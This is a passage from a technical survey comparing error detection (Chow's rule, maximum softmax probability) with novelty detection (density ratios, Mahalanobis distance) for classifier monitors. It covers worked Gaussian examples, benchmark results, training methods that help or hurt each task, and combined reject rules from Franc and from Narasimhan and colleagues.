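Novel inputs can have a higher density under the familiar distribution than familiar inputs do. In an example from Zhang and Wischik, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel inputs have the same mean but a much smaller variance ε². The novel inputs cluster where the familiar density is highest, so their average log density under the familiar distribution is higher by (1 − ε²)/2. Similarly, models that learned the density of CIFAR-10 pictures give higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to other CIFAR-10 pictures.

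A classifier can also learn the density ratio from examples of familiar and novel inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that this approach is optimal if the novel examples come from the same source as the novel inputs the monitor will later receive. They also prove that the energy score with outlier training would rank inputs by this ratio if training were perfect.

### Both rules on the same inputs

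In this example, each input is a single number x. There are two equally likely classes, both normally distributed with variance 1, with means −2 and 2. Novel inputs are uniform on the interval from −10 to 10, so their density there is 0.05. Given x, the more likely class has probability 1 / (1 + e^(−4|x|)). In the table, a review costs c = 0.1, and half of all inputs are novel.

| x | Confidence | Familiar density | Density ratio (novel / familiar) | Chow's rule | Novelty rule |
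|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.93 | hold back | pass |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 | 0.25 | pass | pass |
| 8 | almost 1 | 0.000000003 | about 16 million | pass | flag |

At x = 0, the familiar density is about 1.08 times the novel density, so the input is slightly more likely to be familiar than novel. If it is familiar, it is equally likely to belong to either class. At x = 8, the familiar density is about 6 hundred-millionths of the novel density, so the input is almost certainly novel. If it were familiar, it would almost certainly belong to the class with mean 2, which is why the confidence is so high.

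Chow's rule holds back every input between −0.55 and 0.55, which includes 6.8% of familiar inputs. This reduces the share of familiar inputs that get a wrong answer from 2.3% to 0.5%, but it catches only 5.5% of novel inputs. The novelty rule flags every input below −3.66 or above 3.66. It catches 63% of novel inputs and flags 4.8% of familiar ones, but it catches almost none of the classifier's errors on familiar inputs, because those lie near zero. If only one input in a hundred were novel, the novelty rule's limits would move out to −5.46 and 5.46.

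At x = 2, the familiar density is four times the novel density and the classifier's confidence is almost 100%, so both rules let the input through. The classifier is wrong on about one in 3,000 familiar inputs there. A rule that uses only x could catch that error only by holding back all 3,000.

### Where the two rules overlap

The MSP beat guessing at both tasks in all of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, even though the best rules for the two tasks differ. Zhu and colleagues explain this with a similar picture of two normal classes. The region between the classes contains few familiar inputs and the classifier is unsure there, so both rules can flag it. In the example above, the novelty rule narrowly accepts x = 0. If the means were −3 and 3, the familiar density at 0 would drop to 0.0044, less than a tenth of the novel density, and both rules would flag the input.

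How well the MSP detects novelty therefore depends on where the novel inputs lie. With the means at −2 and 2 and uniform novel inputs, most novel inputs lie outside the two classes, where confidence is highest. The MSP's AUROC for novelty is then 20%, far worse than guessing, while the familiar density reaches about 84%. If the classifier stays the same but the novel inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, they cluster between the classes. The density ratio becomes e² / cosh(2x), which is highest at 0 and falls steadily on both sides as confidence rises. The MSP then ranks inputs in the best possible order, with an AUROC of 86%.

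An unseen class that resembles the known ones may still fall outside the gap. Suppose a classifier knows only cats and dogs, and a picture has true probabilities of 0.09 for a cat, 0.01 for a dog and 0.90 for a fox. Because the classifier has no "fox" option, it rescales the first two to 0.9 and 0.1 and appears confident, with an MSP of 0.9. Another picture, with probabilities of 0.6 for a cat and 0.4 for a dog, gets an MSP of only 0.6, although it certainly shows a known animal. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove that with an unseen class, the best novelty rule can amount to rejecting inputs whose MSP exceeds a limit that varies by input. They also derive a rule that combines the MSP with the density ratio and includes Chow's rule and the density-ratio rule as special cases.

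### Uncertainty and distance are not novelty

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this difference to make a general objection to novelty detectors that rely on an ordinary classifier. Such a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. Its probabilities show how unsure it is about which known class to choose, and its features show whether an input looks unusual in the respects that mattered for that choice. Li and colleagues argue that neither shows whether the input comes from a different source, and that no small adjustment can change this.

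In their simplest experiment on distances, they took a network that had learned to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and showed it dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Larger networks had the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on three sets of novel pictures. For each network and set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from labelled examples to separate the features of familiar and novel pictures. Even the oracles made mistakes on the harder sets, which suggests that the features lacked some of the necessary information.

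Much of the information was present, though, and the distance score used it poorly. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a given novel set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But directions that helped detect one set of unseen classes made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs, so a developer without examples of the novel inputs cannot tell which directions to keep.

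Uncertainty was high for some familiar pictures and low for some novel ones. Some ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so high uncertainty about the label is reasonable. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores barely separated these familiar pictures from novel ones, with an AUROC of around 60%. Pictures of striped textures belonged to no known class but got the same confidence as familiar photographs. Averaged across 14 networks and three novel sets, an MSP threshold that passed 95% of familiar pictures also passed 66.5% of novel ones. The average for maximum logit, entropy and energy was also above 60%.

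A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another had the same weakness. At the same kind of threshold, 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from image captions passed as familiar, as did 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles.

### Remedies that fell short

Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies. Adding the MSP to the Mahalanobis distance, which depends on the same features, helped some networks detect textures but gave no consistent advantage on the other sets.

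Training on example outliers improved detection of most unseen classes, but a CIFAR-10 network trained this way lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy under covariate shift, for example on noisy or blurred pictures. The training had lowered its confidence on a wide range of unfamiliar pictures, including ones it could otherwise have classified.

Adding an "anything else" class worked only for novelties that resembled the class's training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It placed bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

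Another proposal is to use only epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having limited data. It is often estimated from how much the predictions of several plausible models differ. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears as familiar data accumulate, even though novel inputs can still appear. In their experiment with a Bayesian final layer, novelty detection got worse as the training set grew. The objection is strongest for a simple model like that one, because the data can determine its few parameters. Flexible networks can make the same predictions on all familiar inputs and still differ on others. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and found that mutual information separated novel pictures best, while the best measure for deciding which answers to trust depended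 on how the user counts errors.

Detection improved slowly with model size. Even for the largest network in the study, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's remaining error on the hardest set was above 5%. The ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle at every size. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks of the same architecture and found that as accuracy rose, novelty detection first improved and then declined.

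The last remedy was to drop the classifier and model the density of familiar inputs directly. Li and colleagues show that a better model of familiar data can be worse at detecting novel inputs. As they distorted a density model of ImageNet features to fit the familiar data less well, it became steadily better at detecting unseen classes. They also imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model that tracks each breed would rate any dog as about 100 times more novel than any cat, which is useless for detecting animals that are neither.

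### How far the objection reaches

The objection combines a logical point with a claim about what detectors can achieve. The logical point is correct, since Chow's rule and the density ratio are different functions regardless of benchmark results. Some researchers have already changed their methods in response. For example, *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) does not use novelty detection to evaluate its uncertainty estimates, on the ground that uncertainty about labels and novelty of inputs need not occur together.

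The claim that these detectors cannot be fixed is less well supported. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different source, but that probability depends on p_nov, which is unknown whether or not the method uses a classifier. In the example with two normal classes, the MSP was either the best possible score or worse than guessing, depending only on which novel inputs arrived. This rules out a detector that is reliable for every conceivable novelty, but a detector for a particular kind of change can still work well.

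The measurements fit this narrower reading. At Li and colleagues' threshold, a random score would have let through 95% of novel pictures, while the MSP let through 66.5%. It therefore flagged novel pictures almost seven times as often as familiar ones, which is useful, although a monitor that misses two thirds of novel inputs can't guarantee safety. Some detectors do much better. *AP-OOD* (2026) detected novel inputs to a text-summarisation model with an average AUROC of 96%, using only familiar text for training. The result for sentence pairs is also less alarming than it looks, because the pairs from image captions use the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well have judged many of them correctly. An operator who only wants to prevent errors would be right to let those correctly judged pairs through.

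Later studies support the finding that detectors often miss information that the features contain. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, first corrected a faulty test in which a detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of only 33%. The training data had included office memos, the class that was supposed to be novel. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91%. Across 19 corrected tests, a classifier with labelled novel examples scored between 87% and 100%, and detectors without such examples scored lower. The gap was small for memos, where the Mahalanobis distance scored 94% and the classifier scored 98.5%. It was large for one newsgroup topic, where detectors scored between 51% and 60% and the classifier scored 88%. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, found the same gap in some tasks, but in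 others even a classifier with labelled examples could not detect the novelty.

Labelled examples help only if they resemble what comes later. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) fitted detectors on some novel datasets and tested them on a different one. It attributes an inflated gain in earlier work to detectors having learned to recognise particular datasets. The online shop could run the same test by collecting examples of several kinds of change, such as new products, altered database fields and messages in other languages, fitting the detector on all but one kind, and testing it on the one left out. If the detector misses that kind, the shop knows that it works only for the kinds of change it was fitted on.

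## What experiments show when one detector is used for both tasks

Experiments on classifiers clearly show that error scores and novelty scores rank the same inputs differently. In these experiments, a monitor usually catches fewer errors when a novelty score replaces its error score. Training a network to recognise novel inputs can also make its ordinary mistakes harder to detect, but only some training methods have this effect.

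### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

In 2022, Guérin and colleagues asked how many errors a detector would catch if it flagged every novel image and no familiar one. No such detector exists, but they simulated one by using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from. Their familiar datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number images. They paired each with nine novel datasets: three with unseen classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network fail. They tested two networks on each of the 27 pairs.

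In the tests with unseen classes, the perfect detector's median recall (the share of all errors it caught) was below 93%. In at least half of these tests, it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them ordinary mistakes on familiar images.

That figure depends on how many novel images the test contains. Suppose a share π of the images is novel and the network gets a share e of the familiar ones wrong. It gets every image from an unseen class wrong, so the perfect novelty detector's recall is

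π / (π + (1 − π) e).

| Share of novel images | Recall if 7.5% of familiar answers are wrong | Recall if 25% of familiar answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 80% |
| 10% | 60% | 31% |
| 1% | 12% | 4% |

If half the images are novel and the network gets 7.5% of the familiar ones wrong, the result is close to the reported median. If only one image in a hundred is novel, which may be closer to everyday use, the same detector misses 88% of the same network's errors. Guérin and colleagues warned that good results on novelty detection can give a false sense of safety, and a test with fewer novel images would have strengthened their case.

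Distorted images also cause false alarms. At the brightness Guérin and colleagues chose, a CIFAR-10 network still got 55% of the pictures right. A perfect novelty detector would flag all of the brightened pictures, so 55% of its alarms would be for correct answers. If the test had equal numbers of normal and brightened pictures and the network got 94% of the normal ones right, the detector would catch 88% of the errors.

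Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis distance, and the results differed between error detection and novelty detection. One of them, Outside-the-Box, flags an input if its features fall outside the range seen in training. It clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for novelty. Someone who chose a monitor from the novelty results alone could have picked the wrong one for catching errors.

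The two tasks also require different data for fitting the monitor. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Because those images are familiar by definition, a novelty detector should learn to accept them, but an error detector should not. When Guérin and colleagues excluded misclassified training images while fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, its average recall for errors rose from 75% to 77%. Precision, the share of alarms that concern a real error, stayed at about 68%.

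### How much a novelty score reveals about errors

A more direct way to compare the tasks is to measure separately how well one score orders right answers, wrong answers and novel inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* did this in 2026 for 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for three of the scores. One of them, GRAM, compares statistics of the features in many layers with those from training.

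| Score | Right against wrong answers, familiar images | Right familiar answers against novel images | Wrong familiar answers against novel images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM separated novel images from familiar ones well, but it was no better than chance at finding errors. A developer could not have learned this from its novelty results. The MSP was much better at finding errors because misclassified familiar images tend to get low confidence. Novel images also tend to get low confidence, so the MSP had trouble telling the two apart.

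Which score detects novelty best can depend on which familiar images are in the test. The AUROC is the share of pairs ordered correctly, so its value for all familiar images is a weighted average of its values for the images the network classified correctly and the ones it got wrong. The standard ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The MSP's overall AUROC for novelty is therefore 0.76 × 90.7 + 0.24 × 67.7 ≈ 85%, which is worse than nearest neighbours (88%) and GRAM (90%). If the test leaves out the images the network got wrong, the MSP ranks first with 91%.

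An earlier paper, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), reported an even larger reversal. It compared the MSP with GradNorm, a score that uses the network's gradients, on a ResNet-50 and four sets of novel images, with each threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images. When every ImageNet validation image counted as familiar, the share of novel images that passed was 27.5 percentage points higher with the MSP than with GradNorm. It was 16.6 points lower when only correctly classified images counted.

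The threshold explains much of the change. The network misclassifies about 24 of every 100 validation images. A threshold that passes 95 of the 100 rejects only five, so at least 19 of the 24 misclassified images must pass. Many of these have a low MSP, so the threshold has to be lower, and novel images with similarly low confidence also pass. The threshold can stay higher if only correctly classified images have to pass.

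Both ways of counting are valid, but they serve different purposes. An operator who wants to know whether the inputs have changed should count every familiar image as familiar, even if the network misclassified it. If the aim is to stop wrong answers, a detector should get no credit for accepting a misclassified image. Papers often state that their aim is to stop wrong answers, but test whether the detector can tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

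Zhu and colleagues therefore proposed a test that counts only whether the monitor passes right answers and stops wrong ones. They ran it for nine scores on 45 classifiers, with four sets of images from unseen classes and four from known classes, which included distorted and stylised pictures. No score consistently beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by a significant margin, and which score had a small lead depended on the threshold. On VGG19, a convolutional network, the MSP made the wrong decision on 31.8% of test images when the threshold was set to pass 99% of correctly classified training images. The figure for ReAct, which clips unusually high feature values before computing the energy score, was 33.7%. When the threshold was set to pass 95%, ReAct was slightly ahead, with 21.2% against 21.8%.

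### The cost of using a novelty score for errors

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) provides the cleanest evidence on swapping scores. It comes from a different group than the human-centric test. Zhu and colleagues kept each network and its answers fixed, changed only the score, and measured how well each score separated right from wrong answers on familiar images. ODIN, the last score in the table, divides the logits by a large number and slightly alters the image before taking the top probability.

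| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.13% | 84.91% | 88.50% | 86.20% |
| Maximum logit | 85.00% | 77.73% | 85.62% | 79.14% |
| Energy | 84.72% | 76.80% | 85.05% | 78.03% |
| ReAct | 79.86% | 74.87% | 85.43% | 68.05% |
| ODIN | 79.45% | 68.95% | 81.02% | 75.71% |

The four novelty scores had a lower AUROC than the MSP in all 24 comparisons, which covered three networks and two datasets. The gap varied widely: with the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, ReAct was one point below the MSP and ODIN was 18 points below. Tests with two other networks on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, showed the same pattern.

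The loss is large enough to matter in practice. The ResNet110 network misclassified 26.7% of the CIFAR-100 test images. The AURC was 8.9% with the MSP, 12.9% with energy and 16.8% with ODIN. The network gave the same answers each time, so the higher AURCs came from the monitor letting through worse answers.

These results seem to contradict Guérin and colleagues, who found that the benefits of ReAct were clearest in their tests on errors, but the tests differ in what they count as an error. Guérin and colleagues included novel images, and the network got many or all of those wrong, so a score that detected novelty also detected many errors. Zhu and colleagues used only familiar images. A developer who reads that a score is "good at detecting failures" therefore needs to know which failures the test contained.

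*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison on video. The study trained networks to recognise human actions from video and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. On three of four datasets, the MSP detected errors clearly better than energy, with an AUROC of 88.3% against 85.0%, 89.3% against 84.8%, and 87.3% against 80.1%. On the fourth, a collection of kitchen scenes, the MSP, energy, entropy and maximum logit all scored between 76.5% and 76.9%, so the choice of score made little difference, but only because none of them detected errors well.

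### When the test covers many kinds of failure

In 2022, before these comparisons, Jaeger and colleagues argued that the usual tests could not show which detector was best. Each research field had its own measures and baselines, so methods with the same purpose were never compared with each other. Most tests also covered only familiar images or only unseen classes, leaving out the many changes in between. Papers on novelty detection cited the classifier's failures as their motivation but tested whether a score could distinguish one dataset from another.

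Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, FD-Shifts, has six familiar datasets, including wildlife photographs and medical images. It adds 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths, unseen kinds of object within known classes, and entirely unseen classes. They ran it on convolutional networks and a vision transformer. In the tests with unseen classes, they removed familiar images that the network had misclassified, so that these errors would not affect the score.

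The table shows the transformer's AURC (lower is better) with familiar images from CIFAR-100. The figures for unseen classes are high because every novel image that passes the detector counts as an error.

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen kinds within known classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Distorted | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
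| Unseen classes: CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| Unseen classes: Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 25.3% | 22.2% |
| Unseen classes: house numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

No other method in the benchmark beat softmax confidence over the full range of failures. Either the maximum softmax probability or an average over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off was best or close to best on every familiar dataset and every shift except unseen classes. The Mahalanobis distance more than doubled the average error rate on unseen kinds within known classes. It probably rejected many correctly classified images because they looked unusual.

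Jaeger and colleagues concluded that novelty scores are worth using only in a narrow range of conditions, mainly when the unseen classes look very different from the known ones. The transformer's results only partly fit this pattern. The Mahalanobis distance also performed best on CIFAR-10 images, which resemble those in CIFAR-100, and it was the worst of the three on house numbers, which do not. A developer therefore cannot predict from visual similarity alone when a novelty score will help.

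Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic also lowered the MSP's measured performance in these experiments. When one logit is far above the others, the computer rounds the top probability to exactly 1, and all images with that value are tied. With the standard 32-bit precision, this happened to 82% of the transformer's results on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. A comparison that doesn't correct for this can make the MSP look several points worse than it is, especially on accurate networks, which give many answers with near-total confidence.

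In 2026, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied the benchmark's method with more scores and stricter statistics. They ranked the scores within each combination of training method and test set, and grouped those whose differences could be due to chance. Probability-based scores still did best for errors, and specialised scores for novelty. The novelty result is more convincing because the tests compared novel images only with correctly classified familiar ones, a rule that favours the MSP.

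Using an error score to detect novelty therefore also has a drawback. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, where all familiar images counted, the MSP was among the lower-ranked novelty scores on average across the 56 networks. SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal signals before computing the energy, had the best average rank, but it did much worse with some training methods than with others.

### Training that helps one task and harms the other

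A developer who switches to a different score can go back to the maximum softmax probability (MSP), because the network still produces its original probabilities. Training changes the network itself, so any damage to error detection may be harder to undo.

Zhu and colleagues tested outlier exposure and LogitNorm, two training methods designed for novelty detection. LogitNorm rescales the logits during training to keep the network from becoming overconfident. After training with each method, they used the MSP to detect errors on familiar images.

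| Training | CIFAR-10, AUROC for errors | CIFAR-100, AUROC for errors | CIFAR-100, AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.13% | 84.91% | 8.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.02% | 83.81% | 10.3% |
| LogitNorm | 88.82% | 79.56% | 11.8% |

These results are for ResNet110. LogitNorm also lowered the AUROC on the other two networks, by two to eight points. Outlier exposure did less harm, lowering the AUROC by at most 2.1 points across the six combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, two of the three drops were about a tenth of a point or less. The AURC still got worse in all six, partly because the networks also became slightly less accurate, at least on CIFAR-10.

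According to Zhu and colleagues, outlier exposure harms error detection because it in effect trains the network to separate familiar images from outliers. This compresses the range of confidence among familiar images, so right and wrong answers get more similar scores. The trade-off may still be worthwhile for a developer who expects many novel inputs, because outlier exposure raised the AUROC for novelty detection by nine points in its original tests on CIFAR-10.

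In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the standard way and a second with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another and mixes the labels to match. CutMix slightly improved accuracy and made it easier to detect handwritten digits as novel, but it worsened the AURC on familiar images. Accuracy and novelty detection alone would therefore favor the CutMix network, but the standard network did better when Li and colleagues scored error detection and novelty detection together.

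The result for CutMix may not generalize far, because it comes from one set of novel images and one novelty score, KL matching, which compares an input's probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that CutMix, Mixup and a recent training recipe with many such techniques tend to make familiar and novel images harder to separate. These techniques narrow the range of the maximum logit, which makes many novelty scores worse. Unlike those scores, KL matching did not get worse on the more accurate networks. With a different score, Li and colleagues might have found that CutMix harmed novelty detection as well.

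Mixup seems to have worsened both error detection and novelty detection, rather than improving one at the expense of the other. It lowered the AUROC for errors on both CIFAR datasets in Zhu and colleagues' tests, and it weakened many novelty scores on ImageNet.

Detection results depend on how the network and score are paired. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the kind of novel image accounted for 34% of the variation in novelty detection results. The combination of training method and score accounted for another 21%, far more than either did alone. Many scores, including ReAct and SCALE, performed best or nearly best on the network with standard training, probably because they were developed on such networks. If detection gets worse after the training method changes, the score may therefore no longer suit the network, even if the network's features still contain the information needed for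 detection.

### Training that helps both

Other methods improve error detection without giving up novelty detection. Zhu and colleagues looked for a "flat minimum", a setting of the network's weights where small changes barely increase the training loss. They reasoned that an answer that stays the same after such changes has a comfortable margin over the alternatives, so a network at a flat minimum should show a larger gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

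The experiments used two known techniques, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SAM first finds the small change to the weights that would increase the loss most, then updates the original weights with the gradient computed at those changed weights. SWA averages the weights from several points late in training. The table gives results for the same ResNet110 architecture, with standard training for comparison.

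| Training | CIFAR-10, AUROC for errors | CIFAR-100, AUROC for errors | CIFAR-100, AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.13% | 84.91% | 8.9% |
| SAM | 94.15% | 86.08% | 7.4% |
| SWA | 93.77% | 86.72% | 6.9% |
| SAM and SWA | 94.07% | 87.38% | 6.7% |

The combination also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.3% to 75.6%, which by itself lowers the AURC. The AURC still fell by about 30% after a correction for accuracy, so the ranking improved too. The expected calibration error fell from 15% to 2.3%. Zhu and colleagues report that the method is also strong on standard tests of novelty detection.

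Their theoretical explanation is weaker than their measurements. It relies on a bound on a classifier's error rate that tightens as the minimum gets flatter. From this they infer that the network comes closer to an ideal classifier, so both probability-based and density-based scores should improve. But a lower error rate does not guarantee a better ranking of the errors that remain. In the same study, accuracy kept rising late in standard training while the AUROC for error detection fell.

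The network was not learning anything about novelty during that decline, so some of the damage to error detection comes from ordinary overtraining rather than from the supposed conflict between the tasks.

Outliers can also help detect errors if training uses them differently. OpenMix blends outliers with familiar images and mixes their labels to match, so that the network learns to lower its confidence gradually. On ResNet110, plain outlier exposure slightly reduced the AUROC for errors, but OpenMix raised it from 90.13% to 92.09% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.91% to 85.83% on CIFAR-100. This suggests that the harm comes from what the network learns to do with outliers rather than from their presence in training.

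Liu and colleagues applied a similar idea to their video networks in 2026. They created artificial outliers by swapping some of the video features with optical-flow features. The more features they swapped, the more of the label they moved from the true class to an extra "outlier" class. They also penalised the network when its combined confidence was lower than its confidence from one source alone. With both changes, the AUROC for errors was up to 1.6 points higher than the best earlier method's. They report that the method also remained effective in tests of novelty detection.

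Li and colleagues designed SURE+ for both tasks, using training techniques from both fields. They report that it is significantly more reliable than earlier methods on a mixture of familiar and novel images. However, their main measures combine the two tasks in one figure, which can rise when one task improves a lot and the other gets slightly worse. SURE+ is therefore good evidence that a developer can improve the system as a whole, but the separate results are needed to establish that neither task suffers.

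Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar result with Deep Gamblers, a method that was not designed to detect novelty. It did best on familiar CIFAR-10 images. When the network ran in the normal way, it was also best on four of the eight novel sets, and ConfidNet was best on the other four.

### Is the trade-off necessary?

Chow's rule is the best decision rule for detecting errors, and the density ratio is the best for detecting novelty. The two rules conflict, which limits how well a single score can do both tasks. Better training can still improve both by making a network's features, logits and probabilities more informative. Flat-minimum training appears to do this, so training for novelty detection often makes error detection worse but does not have to.

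The successes all start from standard training, which evidently leaves room for improvement on both tasks. They do not show whether a tradeoff appears once those improvements have been made. A network of limited size might then have to give up some detail about its known classes to represent differences that matter only for novelty. Researchers would need to train many networks that prioritize the two tasks differently and record the best combinations of error detection and novelty detection that any of them reach, because comparing two or three finished methods cannot reveal that limit.

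## Whether one signal can serve both purposes

A monitor that holds cases for review makes one decision about each case, so it needs one number to compare with a threshold. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best number for a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. This number is the expected error, which Chow's rule uses, plus a multiple of the density ratio, which the best novelty rule uses.

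### The combined rule

Suppose a wrong answer to a familiar input costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and holding a familiar input back costs c. Answering a novel input costs d more than holding it back. Let q be the share of all inputs that are novel, r(x) the probability that the answer is wrong if x is familiar, and g(x) the density ratio p_nov(x) / p_fam(x). The monitor should hold x back if

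r(x) + d · q/(1 − q) · g(x) > c.

Letting the answer through instead of holding it back changes the expected cost by r(x) − c if x is familiar and by d if x is novel. The average change is P(familiar | x) · (r(x) − c) + P(novel | x) · d, and the monitor should hold the answer back when this is positive. Dividing by P(familiar | x) gives the rule, because P(novel | x) / P(familiar | x) equals q/(1 − q) · g(x).

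In the earlier example with two normal classes and uniform novel inputs, let 5% of inputs be novel, with d = 1 and c = 0.2. The density ratio then has a weight of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

| x | Expected error | Density ratio | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.55 | hold back |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 0.014 | pass |
| 8 | almost 0 | about 16 million | about 870,000 | hold back |

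Chow's rule alone would have passed x = 8, and the density ratio alone would have passed x = 0. A single score is therefore enough for this decision if it combines the error probability used in Chow's rule with the density ratio and weights them correctly.

The weight is harder to set because it depends on the share of novel inputs and the loss from acting on one, neither of which can be determined from the model's outputs. The next table keeps the losses fixed and changes only the share.

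| Novel share | Monitor holds back | Familiar inputs held back | Novel inputs held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | x within 0.36 of zero or beyond ±4.96 | 4% | 54% |
| 5% | x within 0.41 of zero or beyond ±4.33 | 6% | 61% |
| 20% | x within 0.69 of zero or beyond ±3.52 | 15% | 72% |
| 50% | everything | 100% | 100% |

When half of all inputs are novel, even x = 2 has a combined score of 0.25, so the policy with the lowest loss is one that holds back every input.

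In this example, using the wrong weight does less damage than ignoring novelty, as Chow's rule does. Suppose 20% of inputs are novel but the monitor still uses the weight for 5%, and holding back a novel input incurs no loss. The average loss per input is then 0.094, compared with 0.084 for the correct weight and 0.207 for Chow's rule, so a rough guess at the novel share achieves about nine tenths of the possible reduction.

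Many operators cannot say in numbers how bad each kind of mistake is. Franc and colleagues prove that the best score has the same form if the operator instead sets a minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and a maximum share of novel inputs to accept. Those limits then determine the weight and the threshold.

The sum doesn't show why the monitor raised an alarm. A reviewer who receives x = 0 must choose between two known classes, while x = 8 needs a reviewer who can work out what the input is. In the online shop, the overpaid three-for-two refund needs a correction, and the subscription request needs a new policy. A monitor can use the sum to decide whether to raise an alarm and still record both parts of the sum for the reviewer.

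### What the second score added in tests

Franc and colleagues first tested the rule on synthetic data, for which they knew every probability. Three familiar classes followed normal distributions with means −1, 1 and 3, and the novel inputs clustered tightly around 3. The monitor had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones.

| Score | Error rate among accepted familiar inputs | AUROC for novelty |
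|---|---|---|
| Density ratio only | 15.7% | 88% |
| Expected error only | could not meet both limits | 76% |
| Expected error + 0.2 × density ratio | 14.3% | 86% |
| Expected error + density ratio, best weight | 13.3% | 88% |

The expected error failed because the novel inputs lay in the middle of the third class, where the classifier is confident. The density ratio met the limits but accepted more errors than necessary. A fixed weight of 0.2 gave part of the benefit.

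The gains on real images were much smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the monitor had to accept 80% of familiar images and at most 21% of novel ones. The error rate among accepted familiar images was 0.676% with MSP, 0.665% with nearest-neighbour distance, and 0.652% with both. Using both scores instead of distance alone removes about one error per 8,000 accepted images. A classifier this accurate leaves little room for improvement, so the test cannot show how much a second score would help a weaker classifier.

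The way Franc and colleagues measured performance also favoured the pair. Their definition of the measure uses the same sample to choose the weight and threshold and to calculate the reported error rate. A weight of zero turns the pair into MSP, so on that sample the pair can never do worse than MSP alone. Their results also include an exception to their claim that their pairs beat the other methods on every measure. When the familiar images were handwritten digits and the novel ones were pictures of clothing, ReAct had an AUROC for novelty of 98.5%, compared with 96.2% for nearest neighbours plus MSP.

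### Adding scores or multiplying them

Narasimhan and colleagues reached a rule of the same form from a different starting point, a fixed budget for the share of inputs that the monitor may hold back. Their monitor holds x back if

(1 − c_in − c_out) · r(x) + c_out · g(x) > c_in,

where c_in is the price of holding back a familiar input and c_out the price of letting a novel one through. Setting c_out to zero gives Chow's rule, and setting c_in + c_out to 1 gives a threshold on the density ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that the extra cost of using estimates has a limit, which shrinks as the estimated class probabilities and density ratio approach the true ones.

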